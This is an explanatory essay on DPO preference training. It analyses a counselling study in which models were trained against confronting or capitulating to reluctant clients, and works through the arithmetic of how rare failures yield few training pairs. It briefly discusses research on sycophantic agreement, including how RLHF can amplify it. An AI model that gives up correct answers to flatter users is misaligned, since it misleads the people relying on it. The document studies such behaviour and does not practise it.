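# How a base model's own failure rate limits what preference training can change

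## Preference pairs, rejected responses and failure rates

Preference training is a late stage in developing a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label the better one "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and adjust the model to produce responses more like the chosen ones. They use preference training to make answers clearer and more useful, and to remove failures such as flattery, needless refusals or help with dangerous requests. The rejected responses often come from the model being trained. If that model seldom commits a particular failure, its responses contain few examples of it, and training against the failure may change very little.

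### From sampled responses to a trained model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Only then does preference training begin. Its older form goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers give the fine-tuned model a prompt $x$ and sample two answers, and a human labeller picks the better one. After many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to any response $y$. The fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between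 their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a response with a 2-point lead has about an 88% chance. The developers then run reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts away from the fine-tuned model.

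According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, most current work with DPO, the shortcut described below, takes its labels from a strong language model rather than from people. Human or model labellers may also rate several responses one by one, after which the developer pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Lambert notes in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that "chosen" only means better than the alternatives shown. Both responses in a pair can therefore be right, or both wrong, and the rejected one may not show the failure that the developer has in mind.

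### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model straight from the pairs by minimising one quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

where

$$m=\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)\big]$$

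Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, $x$ is a prompt, $y^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. The model being trained has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before.

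Each bracket in the second line is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. Subtracting the rejected response's bracket from the chosen response's gives the margin, $m$, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The loss for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which falls as the margin grows. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so $m=0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

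The setting $\beta$ determines how large a margin is needed to reach a given loss. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained models as counsellors with $\beta=0.5$, at which a margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.31. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in their software library, the same margin lowers it only to 0.60, and the model has to move five times as far, to a margin of 10, to reach 0.31. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the trained model nearer the reference. A very large one, as Lambert puts it, leaves a model that barely moves, while a small one allows it to over-optimise.

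The reference model does more than supply a starting line. DPO derives from the RLHF objective, and that objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If one response earns a point less than another, the solution cuts its odds against the better response by a factor of about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. In both cases, it reweights what the starting model could already write. A real run on a limited set of pairs may not reach this solution, and the margin can widen without any visible change in the model's responses.

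DPO is no longer the preferred method everywhere. Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a close variant, but thinks most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results. DPO still needs little enough computing power for small controlled experiments, and each of the counselling runs fitted on a single graphics processor.

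### Which model, and whose responses

In much of machine learning, "base model" means a model that has only been pretrained, but in work on preference training it usually means the model that preference training starts from, which has normally already learned to follow instructions. The three bases that Chen and colleagues trained, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are all instruction-tuned. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family whose DPO stage also starts from an instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning has often made the obvious failures rare before preference training begins.

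A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the model in training, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, a different model or an old dataset. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data for an update must come from the most recent version of the model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small threshold, whatever its source. A response written by a different model can therefore be off-policy by the first definition and on-policy by this one.

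Some evidence suggests that the source of the responses matters. In *CroCo* (2026), a project on multilingual models, DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from a different model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. However, the chosen and rejected responses both changed source, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rejected ones.

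To isolate the effect of the rejected responses, an experiment has to keep the chosen responses fixed and vary the rejected pool, the set of responses that supplies the rejected half of each pair. A pool can be on-policy, off-policy or mixed, and it can contain one kind of failure or several. Chen and colleagues built their training sets this way, with shared chosen responses and a different failure in each rejected pool.

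### The failure rate

The failure rate, $p$, is the share of a model's own responses that show the behaviour the developer wants to penalise. It is tempting to treat it as a fact about the model. It is a fact about the model, a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$ and a sampling temperature $T$ together:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\Pr_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big(y\text{ shows the failure}\big)\Big]$$

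Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0, called "greedy decoding", it always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often.

Failure rates depend a good deal on the prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models produce absurdly long or repetitive responses, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model. They warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates those rates by taking the openings of real past conversations, sampling the new model's next response to each, and checking the responses for misbehaviour.

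Temperature matters too, though less predictably. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled a small instruction-tuned model 100 times on each prompt and found unsafe or otherwise faulty responses 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of refusals, found that the compliance rate did not consistently rise or fall with temperature, but inconsistency increased. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts drew both refusals and compliance across repeated runs at temperature 0, compared with 12% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of this inconsistency comes from errors by the judge that labels the responses, which is another reason to treat small failure rates with care.

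An average failure rate can also hide how failures are spread across prompts. When Broadwater took three samples per prompt from four models at temperature 0, about 82% of prompt-model combinations showed no failures, while several prompts produced failures all three times. The spread matters as much as the average for preference training, because a preference pair requires a good and a bad response to the same prompt. A model that always fails on a tenth of its prompts and a model that fails a tenth of the time on every prompt both have $p=0.1$, but only the second gives a developer both kinds of response to the same prompt.

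Chen and colleagues call a model's rates of several different failures, measured on the same prompts, its failure profile. Their measurements differed greatly between conditions. Qwen3-8B met their standard for a good counselling response 51.5% of the time at temperature 0.9 and 85.2% of the time under greedy decoding. The two figures come from different sets of responses and prompts, so temperature may not account for the whole gap, but measuring only the greedy responses would have made the model seem much less prone to failure than it was in the samples that supplied its training pairs.

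### Four responses to one prompt

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to train away sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer or endorses a false claim to agree with the user. In one training prompt, a user asks the model to confirm that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. The user says they learned this at school and are quite sure of it. The developer samples four responses from the base model, and a judge scores each from 1 to 5.

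| Response | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Polite correction with a one-line explanation | 5 |
| B | The same correction in other words | 5 |
| C | Correction at the end of three paragraphs on the Ming dynasty | 4 |
| D | Correction, plus a scolding for believing such a thing | 2 |

The resulting pairs depend on the pairing rule. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs the best and worst of five samples only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. Here that gives one pair, with A or B chosen and D rejected. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on AI research agents, matches the top two responses with the bottom two and discards pairs with tied scores. That gives four pairs, two that reject C for padding and two that reject D for scolding. Neither rule produces a pair that rejects sycophantic agreement, because none of the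 four responses agreed with the user. If D had been another polite correction scoring 5, the first rule would have produced no pairs.

Sampling more responses helps, but slowly. The expected number of failures among $N$ independent responses is $Np$. If the base model agrees with this user 2% of the time, four samples contain 0.08 agreeing responses on average, and the developer needs about fifty to expect one. The developer can also write an agreeing response by hand, or have another model write it, and pair it with A. This provides a pair, but it is less clear whether training on it changes anything, since the base model would hardly ever have written that response.

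The case illustrates two general points. First, a rare failure leaves little to reduce (a rate of 2% cannot fall by more than 2 percentage points) and provides few on-policy examples to learn from. Second, which behaviour changes depends on what the rejected responses contain. The developer meant to penalise agreement, but the pairs penalise scolding and padding, so a model trained on enough of them might well become gentler and briefer without changing how often it agrees.

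Two results give reason to doubt this simple version of the claim. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in the trained models' performance, whereas better chosen responses consistently helped. Overall performance need not track the rate of any single failure, so the rejected responses could still matter in narrower ways. The result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* is harder to reconcile with the claim. The sycophancy of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses predicted the sycophancy of the model trained on them, even though the pairs themselves were neutral.

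## An experiment that penalised two opposite failures

A counsellor can fail a reluctant client by arguing or by giving in, and Chen and colleagues trained language models against each mistake separately. Training against arguing shifted the models' replies in a consistent direction, while training against giving in had little measurable effect. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the base models' failure rates, because all three models argued often and rarely gave in. The raw numbers in their appendix only partly support this explanation.

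### Scoring a reply to a reluctant client

The setting is motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure whether to change a habit such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. When the client argues for staying as they are ("sustain talk"), the counsellor should "roll with resistance" by acknowledging the client's view, leaving the decision with them, and keeping the possibility of change in the conversation. The two opposite failures are capitulating, which means dropping the subject or agreeing that there is no problem, and confronting, which means arguing, warning, lecturing or giving orders.

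Chen and colleagues had a language model score each reply from 0 to 3 on two axes. Goal persistence is 0 if the reply abandons the subject of change, 1 if it drifts, 2 if it keeps the subject in the conversation, and 3 if it also opens a concrete next step. Relational attunement is 0 if the reply opposes the client, 1 if it offers only generic sympathy, 2 if it reflects the client's position accurately, and 3 if it identifies the feeling behind that position or stresses the client's freedom to choose. A score of 2 or more counts as high. A reply that scores high on both axes is classed as rolling with resistance, one high only on attunement as capitulation, one high only on persistence as confrontation, and one low on both as collapse.

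Goal persistence was hard to judge. Two judge models from different families agreed poorly on whether a reply reached a 2, with a Cohen's κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.33. Requiring the judge to quote the words that kept the subject in the conversation raised this to 0.60. Three human coders with counselling training did worse, averaging 0.13 on persistence and 0.42 on attunement, partly because one of them scored pushy replies high on persistence. The coders were more helpful when they compared two replies side by side. Excluding ties, their majority agreed with the judge 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement.

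### Building the pairs

The conversations came from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 counselling demonstrations with expert labels. It yielded 452 points at which a client voiced sustain talk, with 298 used for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing. No topic appeared in more than one of these sets. Candidate replies came from the real therapists, a language model following the principles of motivational interviewing, a language model playing a bad counsellor who capitulates or confronts, and the base model, sampled at temperature 0.9.

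The preference sets draw their chosen replies from the same pool of good replies and differ in λ, the share of rejected replies that are confrontations. The rejected replies are all capitulations at λ = 0 and all confrontations at λ = 1. Each DPO run made three passes through its pairs in batches of 16, with β = 0.5. Different model families wrote the synthetic replies, labelled the training data and judged the results, so no model graded its own output.

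### What the base models did before training

The judge sorted each base model's own replies into the four categories, giving these failure profiles:

| Base model | Confronts | Capitulates | Collapses | Rolls with resistance | Replies judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 30.6% | 235 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 51.5% | 1,808 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 54.7% | 1,797 |

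All three models confronted clients at least three times as often as they capitulated. The estimate for Qwen2.5 is rough because it is based on only eight capitulations in 235 replies (3.4%).

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to alignment training, which makes models helpful and assertive. Other counselling studies suggest that it also depends on the prompt and the model. Their own prompt was plain: it gave the topic and the client's reason for coming, and asked for one to four sentences. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, instead wrote a detailed prompt and had ten models supply the therapist's side of 96 transcripts, one turn at a time. Their raters counted no confrontation, or any other behaviour that breaks the rules of motivational interviewing, from any of the ten. (The models had an easier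 job, because a psychiatrist had written the earlier therapist turns to be as faithful to the method as possible.)

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 counselling models on simulated clients who resist. GPT-5.4 and the other general-purpose models mostly responded by explaining and asking for information, and avoided engaging with the resistance. On the attunement scale described above, some of that explaining might have counted as lecturing. Still, a developer couldn't assume that a different model, or the same model with a better prompt, would confront clients a third of the time.

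### What training changed

Absolute scores barely showed the effects of training, because Qwen3's greedy replies already averaged 2.92 out of 3 for goal persistence. Chen and colleagues therefore showed a judge two unlabelled replies to the same client, one from the trained model and one from its base. The judge picked the reply that better stuck to the session's goal and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. The trained model's win rate is the share of the 142 test contexts in which it won, with ties counting as half, so 0.50 means no difference from the base.

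| Base model | Rejected failure | Pairs | Runs | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Confrontation | 527 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | Capitulation | 499 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Confrontation | 700 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capitulation | 20 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confrontation | 310 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Capitulation | 47 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

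The experiment's most secure result is that penalising confrontation lowered goal persistence. Persistence fell in all nine runs, and in eight of them the drop was significant at the 1% level without pooling. Relabelling Qwen3's training data with a different judge gave almost the same averages, 0.41 for persistence and 0.58 for attunement.

The gain in attunement is less dependable. Qwen3 clearly improved, but Qwen2.5 did not. None of Llama's three runs shows a significant gain on its own, and pooling them treats 426 comparisons as independent when they cover the same 142 contexts three times.

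Qwen3 changed mostly by pushing clients less. The share of its replies containing phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22%, while their length barely changed. In one example, a client says they don't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over the whole evening. The base model replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The trained model called the client's remark a good point and didn't pursue the subject. Llama instead gave shorter answers and more often used phrases that reflect the client's words back, which rose from 54% to 66% of replies.

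They also trained Qwen3 on mixtures between the two extremes. The table shows one run at each setting, all with the same random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The pair counts for the mixtures follow from λ and a total of 996 pairs.

| λ | Capitulation pairs | Confrontation pairs | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 499 | 0 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
| 0.25 | 747 | 249 | 0.458 | 0.528 |
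| 0.5 | 498 | 498 | 0.423 | 0.577 |
| 0.75 | 249 | 747 | 0.408 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0 | 527 | 0.380 | 0.606 |

Goal persistence falls at every step and attunement generally rises, so no mixture improved attunement without reducing goal persistence. However, the mixed sets are about twice the size of the sets at either end, so the amount of training changes along with λ.

Lowering β, which loosens the constraint to the reference model, made the trade-off worse, but only at β = 0.05. There, the model trained against confrontation fell to 0.26 on persistence and rose to 0.73 on attunement. At β = 0.3 its win rates were identical to those at β = 0.5 with the same seed, so only one setting supports the steady increase that Chen and colleagues describe. They report no low-β run for training against capitulation. Such a run would have tested whether that training had no effect or only a weak one.

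They also tried prompting Qwen3 without training, adding one sentence that told it to roll with the client's resistance, honour their autonomy without arguing, and keep the session's direction open. Attunement rose to 0.81, far above anything training achieved at the standard β, and goal persistence was 0.45. They conclude that attunement need not reduce persistence and that the optimisation causes the loss. The prompt certainly gave a better trade-off than training. But the 95% interval for its persistence score, 0.37 to 0.53, is consistent with both no loss and a loss as large as the one from training.

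### Where the capitulation pairs came from

Chen and colleagues say the capitulation results are weak because the base models almost never capitulate, "so there is no gradient to act on". Training data was indeed scarce for Qwen2.5 and Llama, whose capitulation pairs came from their own replies and numbered only 20 and 47. With batches of 16 and three passes, that allows at most six updates to Qwen2.5 and nine to Llama. Almost any training would appear to have no effect after six updates, and Chen and colleagues accept that these two runs are not well-powered tests.

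Qwen3 is different because it had 499 capitulation pairs, nearly as many as its 527 confrontation pairs. A model that rarely capitulates could not easily have supplied all 499.

The appendix does not break the pairs down by source, but the totals allow an estimate. The judge had scored 3,101 candidate replies before the base model's own samples were added, and 4,909 afterwards. The difference of 1,808, or four replies for each of the 452 contexts, matches the number behind Qwen3's failure profile. At Qwen3's capitulation rate of 8.5%, about 154 of those replies were capitulations. The full pool contained 1,097 capitulations, so roughly 86% came from elsewhere, presumably mostly from the model playing a bad counsellor. Qwen3's own samples made up a larger share of the confrontations, about 629 of 1,469, or 43%.

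Only 298 of the 452 contexts were used for training. If Qwen3's capitulations were spread evenly across contexts, about 100 of them fell in the training contexts, but 499 training pairs needed a capitulation as the rejected reply. Unless the same replies were reused in several pairs, about 400 pairs must have rejected a reply that Qwen3 did not write. The same calculation gives about 415 of Qwen3's own confrontations for the 527 pairs that rejected a confrontation, so that set could have been largely on-policy.

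This is an inference, and it would be weaker if replies were reused. It also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' statement that they used on-policy rejected replies throughout. But two of their own examples support it. They describe the rejected reply in one capitulation pair as synthetic, and say of another that the base models almost never produce such a reply.

If the estimate is right, the rejected replies in the two Qwen3 runs differed in who wrote them as well as in which failure they showed. The lack of effect could then be due to the source of the replies, the rarity of the behaviour, or both. It was not due to a lack of pairs. The gradient also can't have been literally missing, because DPO computes a gradient from any pair, whoever wrote it, though that gradient may have little effect on the replies the model actually gives.

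The low number of ties suggests that training did change most of Qwen3's replies. After the models were trained against capitulation, the judge called only 41 of Qwen3's 142 persistence comparisons ties, compared with 96 for Qwen2.5 and 89 for Llama. The rest split into 53 wins and 48 losses, so the changes don't seem to have had a consistent direction. Ties are a crude measure of change, though, because a judge may pick a winner between two nearly equal replies.

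### Almost nothing to improve

A simpler explanation is that the test left too little room for improvement. Training against capitulation should raise goal persistence, but Qwen3 already averaged 2.923 out of 3 on the test contexts, a total shortfall of 11 points over 142 replies. A capitulation scores at most 1 for persistence, losing at least 2 points, so the base model capitulated in at most five test contexts. Turning all five from ties into wins would have raised the trained model's win rate by less than 0.02, which is too small a change to detect when the 95% interval around the measured 0.52 runs from 0.44 to 0.60.

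So the experiment could hardly have detected an effect even if training had eliminated capitulation. This supports the more modest part of the claim, that a rare failure leaves little to reduce. Training may still have reduced capitulation at temperature 0.9, where the base rate of 8.5% left more room for improvement, but Chen and colleagues tested only greedy replies after training. They also did not report how often the trained models confronted clients, so there is no direct before-and-after count of confrontation, even in the arm that worked, which penalised it.

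No run or prompt in the experiment raised goal persistence above 0.52. Without a case where it clearly rose, it is hard to know whether the comparison would have detected an improvement.

### The chosen replies may explain part of the cost

As one baseline, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 to imitate the chosen replies alone. Its goal persistence fell to 0.35, lower than in any of the nine runs that penalised confrontation, while attunement stayed near parity at 0.52. They rightly stress that this baseline does not reproduce the full trade-off, but it does reproduce the drop in goal persistence without penalising confrontation.

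A chosen reply needed only a 2 for persistence, and Qwen3 already averaged close to 3 with greedy decoding, so imitating gentler replies could easily make it less persistent. Plain fine-tuning also has no reference model to constrain it, so the size of its drop isn't strictly comparable with DPO's.

If the chosen replies make the model less persistent, another possible explanation for the flat capitulation result is that two effects roughly cancel. Capitulation pairs reward persistence because the rejected reply abandons the goal, and this could offset the effect of the chosen replies. Confrontation pairs do little to protect persistence because both replies usually keep pursuing the goal.

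The mixtures offer a weak test of this. If capitulation pairs did nothing, a set with 498 of them and 498 confrontation pairs should have about the same effect as 527 confrontation pairs alone. Goal persistence was a little higher with the mixture, 0.423 against 0.380, as we would expect if the two kinds of pairs offset each other. At λ = 0.75 the model trained on considerably more confrontation pairs than at λ = 1 and still lost less persistence. But the three runs at λ = 1 range from 0.380 to 0.426, so these gaps could easily be chance.

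Llama's capitulation run also fits the idea. Its goal persistence fell slightly, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties (p ≈ 0.009), although the training should have raised it. Chen and colleagues put the drop at about a third of the one from penalising confrontation, but their own win rates put it at more than half (0.067 below parity, compared with 0.123). They suggest describing the capitulation results as "inert or nearly so". That seems fair for the three models together, but Llama's drop comes from only 47 pairs in a single run and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

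The confrontation results pose a separate problem for the failure-rate explanation. If a model's own failure rate governed how far training could move it, Qwen2.5 should have moved most. It confronted clients in 60% of its replies, against 24% for Llama, and had more than twice as many pairs. Yet the two models lost about the same amount of goal persistence, and Qwen2.5 gained no attunement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that the gain depends on how much of a model's confrontation was gratuitous and how much served the goal, but they did not test this. A model may need some failures of its own for training to act on, but in these results more failures did not come with a larger effect.

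The way replies were compared may also account for some of the loss. The judge in the side-by-side comparisons chose which reply better kept the session's goal alive, without the rule about quoting specific words. A reply that lectures does keep the goal alive in a sense, and one of the human coders scored pushing that way. Removing lectures might therefore lower the win rate even when the gentler reply serves the client equally well. But this can't explain all of the loss, because in the beer example the trained model dropped a concern worth raising.

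### The result for scripted failures

Chen and colleagues also trained only on scripted failures, which the model produced by playing a bad counsellor. DPO ranked the chosen reply higher in nearly 80% of the training pairs, but the model's own replies stayed the same. They draw the broader conclusion that only training on a model's own failures can change its replies, and cite *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which compares fine-tuning methods and recommends using such data.

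The evidence for this in the counselling experiment is thin. The reported scores for scripted confrontations are 0.482 for goal persistence and 0.542 for attunement. Another part of the appendix gives the same two scores for an initial pilot that made one pass through the data at half the later learning rate, and attributes the failure to too small an update. It looks very much as if the same pilot is being used as evidence for two explanations.

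By the time the main runs produced an effect, the base model's own failures had been added to the training data, the number of passes had tripled and the learning rate had doubled. Any of these changes could have caused the effect. A fair test would be to train on scripted confrontations alone at the final settings, but the paper reports no such run.

Qwen3's capitulation run may be the nearest thing to it, if most of its rejected replies were indeed scripted. That run used the full settings and moved neither axis, as their claim predicts. But the test replies had at most five capitulations to remove, so the run would probably have shown no change whoever wrote the rejected replies.

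### A task where the model often gives in

The experiment lacks a base model that capitulates often. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, found one by changing the task. They studied therapy dialogues with autistic children, in which the therapist should not praise a wrong answer or follow the child off topic. Qwen2.5-7B capitulated 64% of the time on test prompts written to provoke those mistakes, though it was one of the models that almost never capitulated to resisting adults.

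Fine-tuning on real therapy dialogues reduced the rate of giving in to 42%. DPO on 912 pairs then cut it to 13%, while further fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone reached only 32%. These figures come from GPT-4.1, and a human expert's ratings of the fine-tuned and DPO models were close to them. So preference training can substantially reduce giving in when a model does it often, and here the rejected replies seem to have helped a good deal. After preference training, however, the replies were nearly twice as long and more repetitive.

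When the fine-tuned Qwen model gave in, its reply became the rejected one and GPT-4.1 edited it into a better one. When it did not, its reply became the chosen one and GPT-4.1 wrote a failing reply to reject. Lai and colleagues used the same pairs to train two other models, for which even the Qwen replies were off-policy. DPO still lowered their failure rates, from 39% to 21% for a Chinese version of Llama 3 and from 36% to 20% for Yi-1.5-9B. Those drops are smaller than Qwen's, as one would expect if a model learns more from its own failures. But two related methods, SimPO and CPO, worked better on the Llama model than on Qwen with the same data, so the pattern may have more to do with the models than with who wrote the replies.

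## How the failure rate limits pairs, change and detection

The counselling experiment could not separate the effect of capitulation being rare from the effect of where the rejected replies came from, but arithmetic can show the effect of rarity alone. A low failure rate leaves a developer with few preference pairs, little room for improvement, and changes too small for most tests to detect. The limit on improvement is milder than it first appears, at least for an ideal training method.

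Suppose the developer from the Great Wall example now has 1,000 prompts, each from a user who holds some false belief. The developer samples eight responses to each prompt from one of three base models, which agree with the user 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the time. (The higher two are close to Qwen3's confrontation rate and Qwen2.5's capitulation rate in the counselling experiment.)

### Few failures, few pairs

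A prompt can supply an on-policy pair about agreement only if its samples are mixed, with at least one response that agrees with the user and at least one that doesn't. If each of $k$ responses fails independently with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^k$ and none of them fails with probability $(1-p)^k$. What remains is the chance of a mixed set:

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

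| Failure rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80.6% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 38.6% | 85.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

With eight samples per prompt, the developer gets about 968 mixed prompts from the 35% model, 216 from the 3% model and 8 from the 0.1% model. Each mixed prompt takes about 8 responses at a failure rate of 35%, 37 at 3% and 1,000 at 0.1%. When failures are rare, the formula is close to $kp$, so doubling the samples per prompt roughly doubles the number of mixed prompts and leaves the number of responses per mixed prompt about the same.

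The developer could take several pairs from each mixed prompt by matching every failing response with every good one. The expected number of pairs per prompt is then $k(k-1)p(1-p)$, or 12.7, 1.6 and 0.06 for the three models. This gives the 3% model many more pairs, but most of its mixed prompts contain a single failure, and the model probably learns little more about agreement from seven pairs that share one rejected response than from one pair.

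The calculations so far assume that every prompt has the same failure rate. Real prompts differ, and for a given average failure rate, these differences can only reduce the expected number of mixed sets, because each equal increase in a prompt's failure rate adds less to its chance of a mixed set than the one before. With eight samples, raising the failure rate from 0% to 10% raises that chance from zero to 57%, while going from 40% to 50% adds only one percentage point. If the 3% model fails 30% of the time on 100 of the prompts and never on the other 900, the developer can expect 94 mixed sets instead of 216.

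The effect can be large in practice. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. Its success rate was about 39%. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 2% would have produced eight identical results, but 51.4% did. The model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded on all eight for another 17.1%. During training, the share of problems with identical results fell slowly as the number of attempts increased, from 62% with four attempts to 48% with eight, 37% with sixteen and 31% with thirty-two.

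Developers commonly discard prompts whose sampled responses all get the same score. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled sixteen answers to each mathematics problem, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and dropped the problem if all sixteen scores were the same. Some recipes are stricter. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept a helpfulness pair only if the best of four responses scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) selected prompts whose responses varied enough in helpfulness or safety before building any pairs.

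Published yields give some idea of the losses. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone screen had worked. It sampled five judgements on each of 880 inputs and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, which left 559 pairs. An input could supply two pairs, so between 280 and 559 inputs contributed, or 32% to 64%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) started with 60,850 prompts and four responses to each, and ended with 12,204 pairs for its smaller model and 14,679 for its larger one, or about one pair for every five prompts and one for every four. Its rules also took length and the language of the model's reasoning into account, so ties explain only part of the loss.

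Even a pair that survives these rules may not contain the failure, as in the Great Wall example. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, had this problem after fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about safety policies. Fine-tuning raised its share of safe responses on a test set of harmful prompts from 76% to 96%. They then sampled its responses to 3,000 more prompts from the same collection and ranked them with a safety classifier. The top-ranked and bottom-ranked reasoning followed the policies about equally well, so DPO would have had little to learn from such pairs. Fine-tuning had left too few failures to sample, so they had to induce new ones.

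Errors by the judge do more harm when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches every case of agreement but wrongly flags 1% of the good responses. Among 8,000 responses from the 35% model, it flags 2,800 real failures and 52 good responses, which hardly matters. From the 3% model, it flags 240 real failures and 78 good responses. From the 0.1% model, it flags 8 real failures and 80 good responses, so about nine in ten of the "rejected" responses would be good. A developer who looked only at the number of pairs might think the 0.1% model had produced a small but workable training set.

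### How far ideal training would move the rate

Having too few pairs is a practical problem that more sampling could in principle solve. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what would happen if training had unlimited data and found the exact best solution. Their analysis covers any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show.

Their result follows in a few lines from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. (Shapira and colleagues write the factor as $e^{\beta r}$. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one in DPO, so a larger value in their paper means a stronger push away from the base model. The equations here keep DPO's $\beta$.)

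On a given prompt, let $m_1$ be the average of this factor over the base model's failing responses and $m_0$ its average over the others:

$$m_1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{failure}\big],\qquad m_0=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{no failure}\big]$$

Before rescaling, the failing responses have a total weight of $p\,m_1$ and the others $(1-p)\,m_0$. The new failure rate $p'$ is the failing share of the sum:

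$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{Z},\qquad Z=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$$

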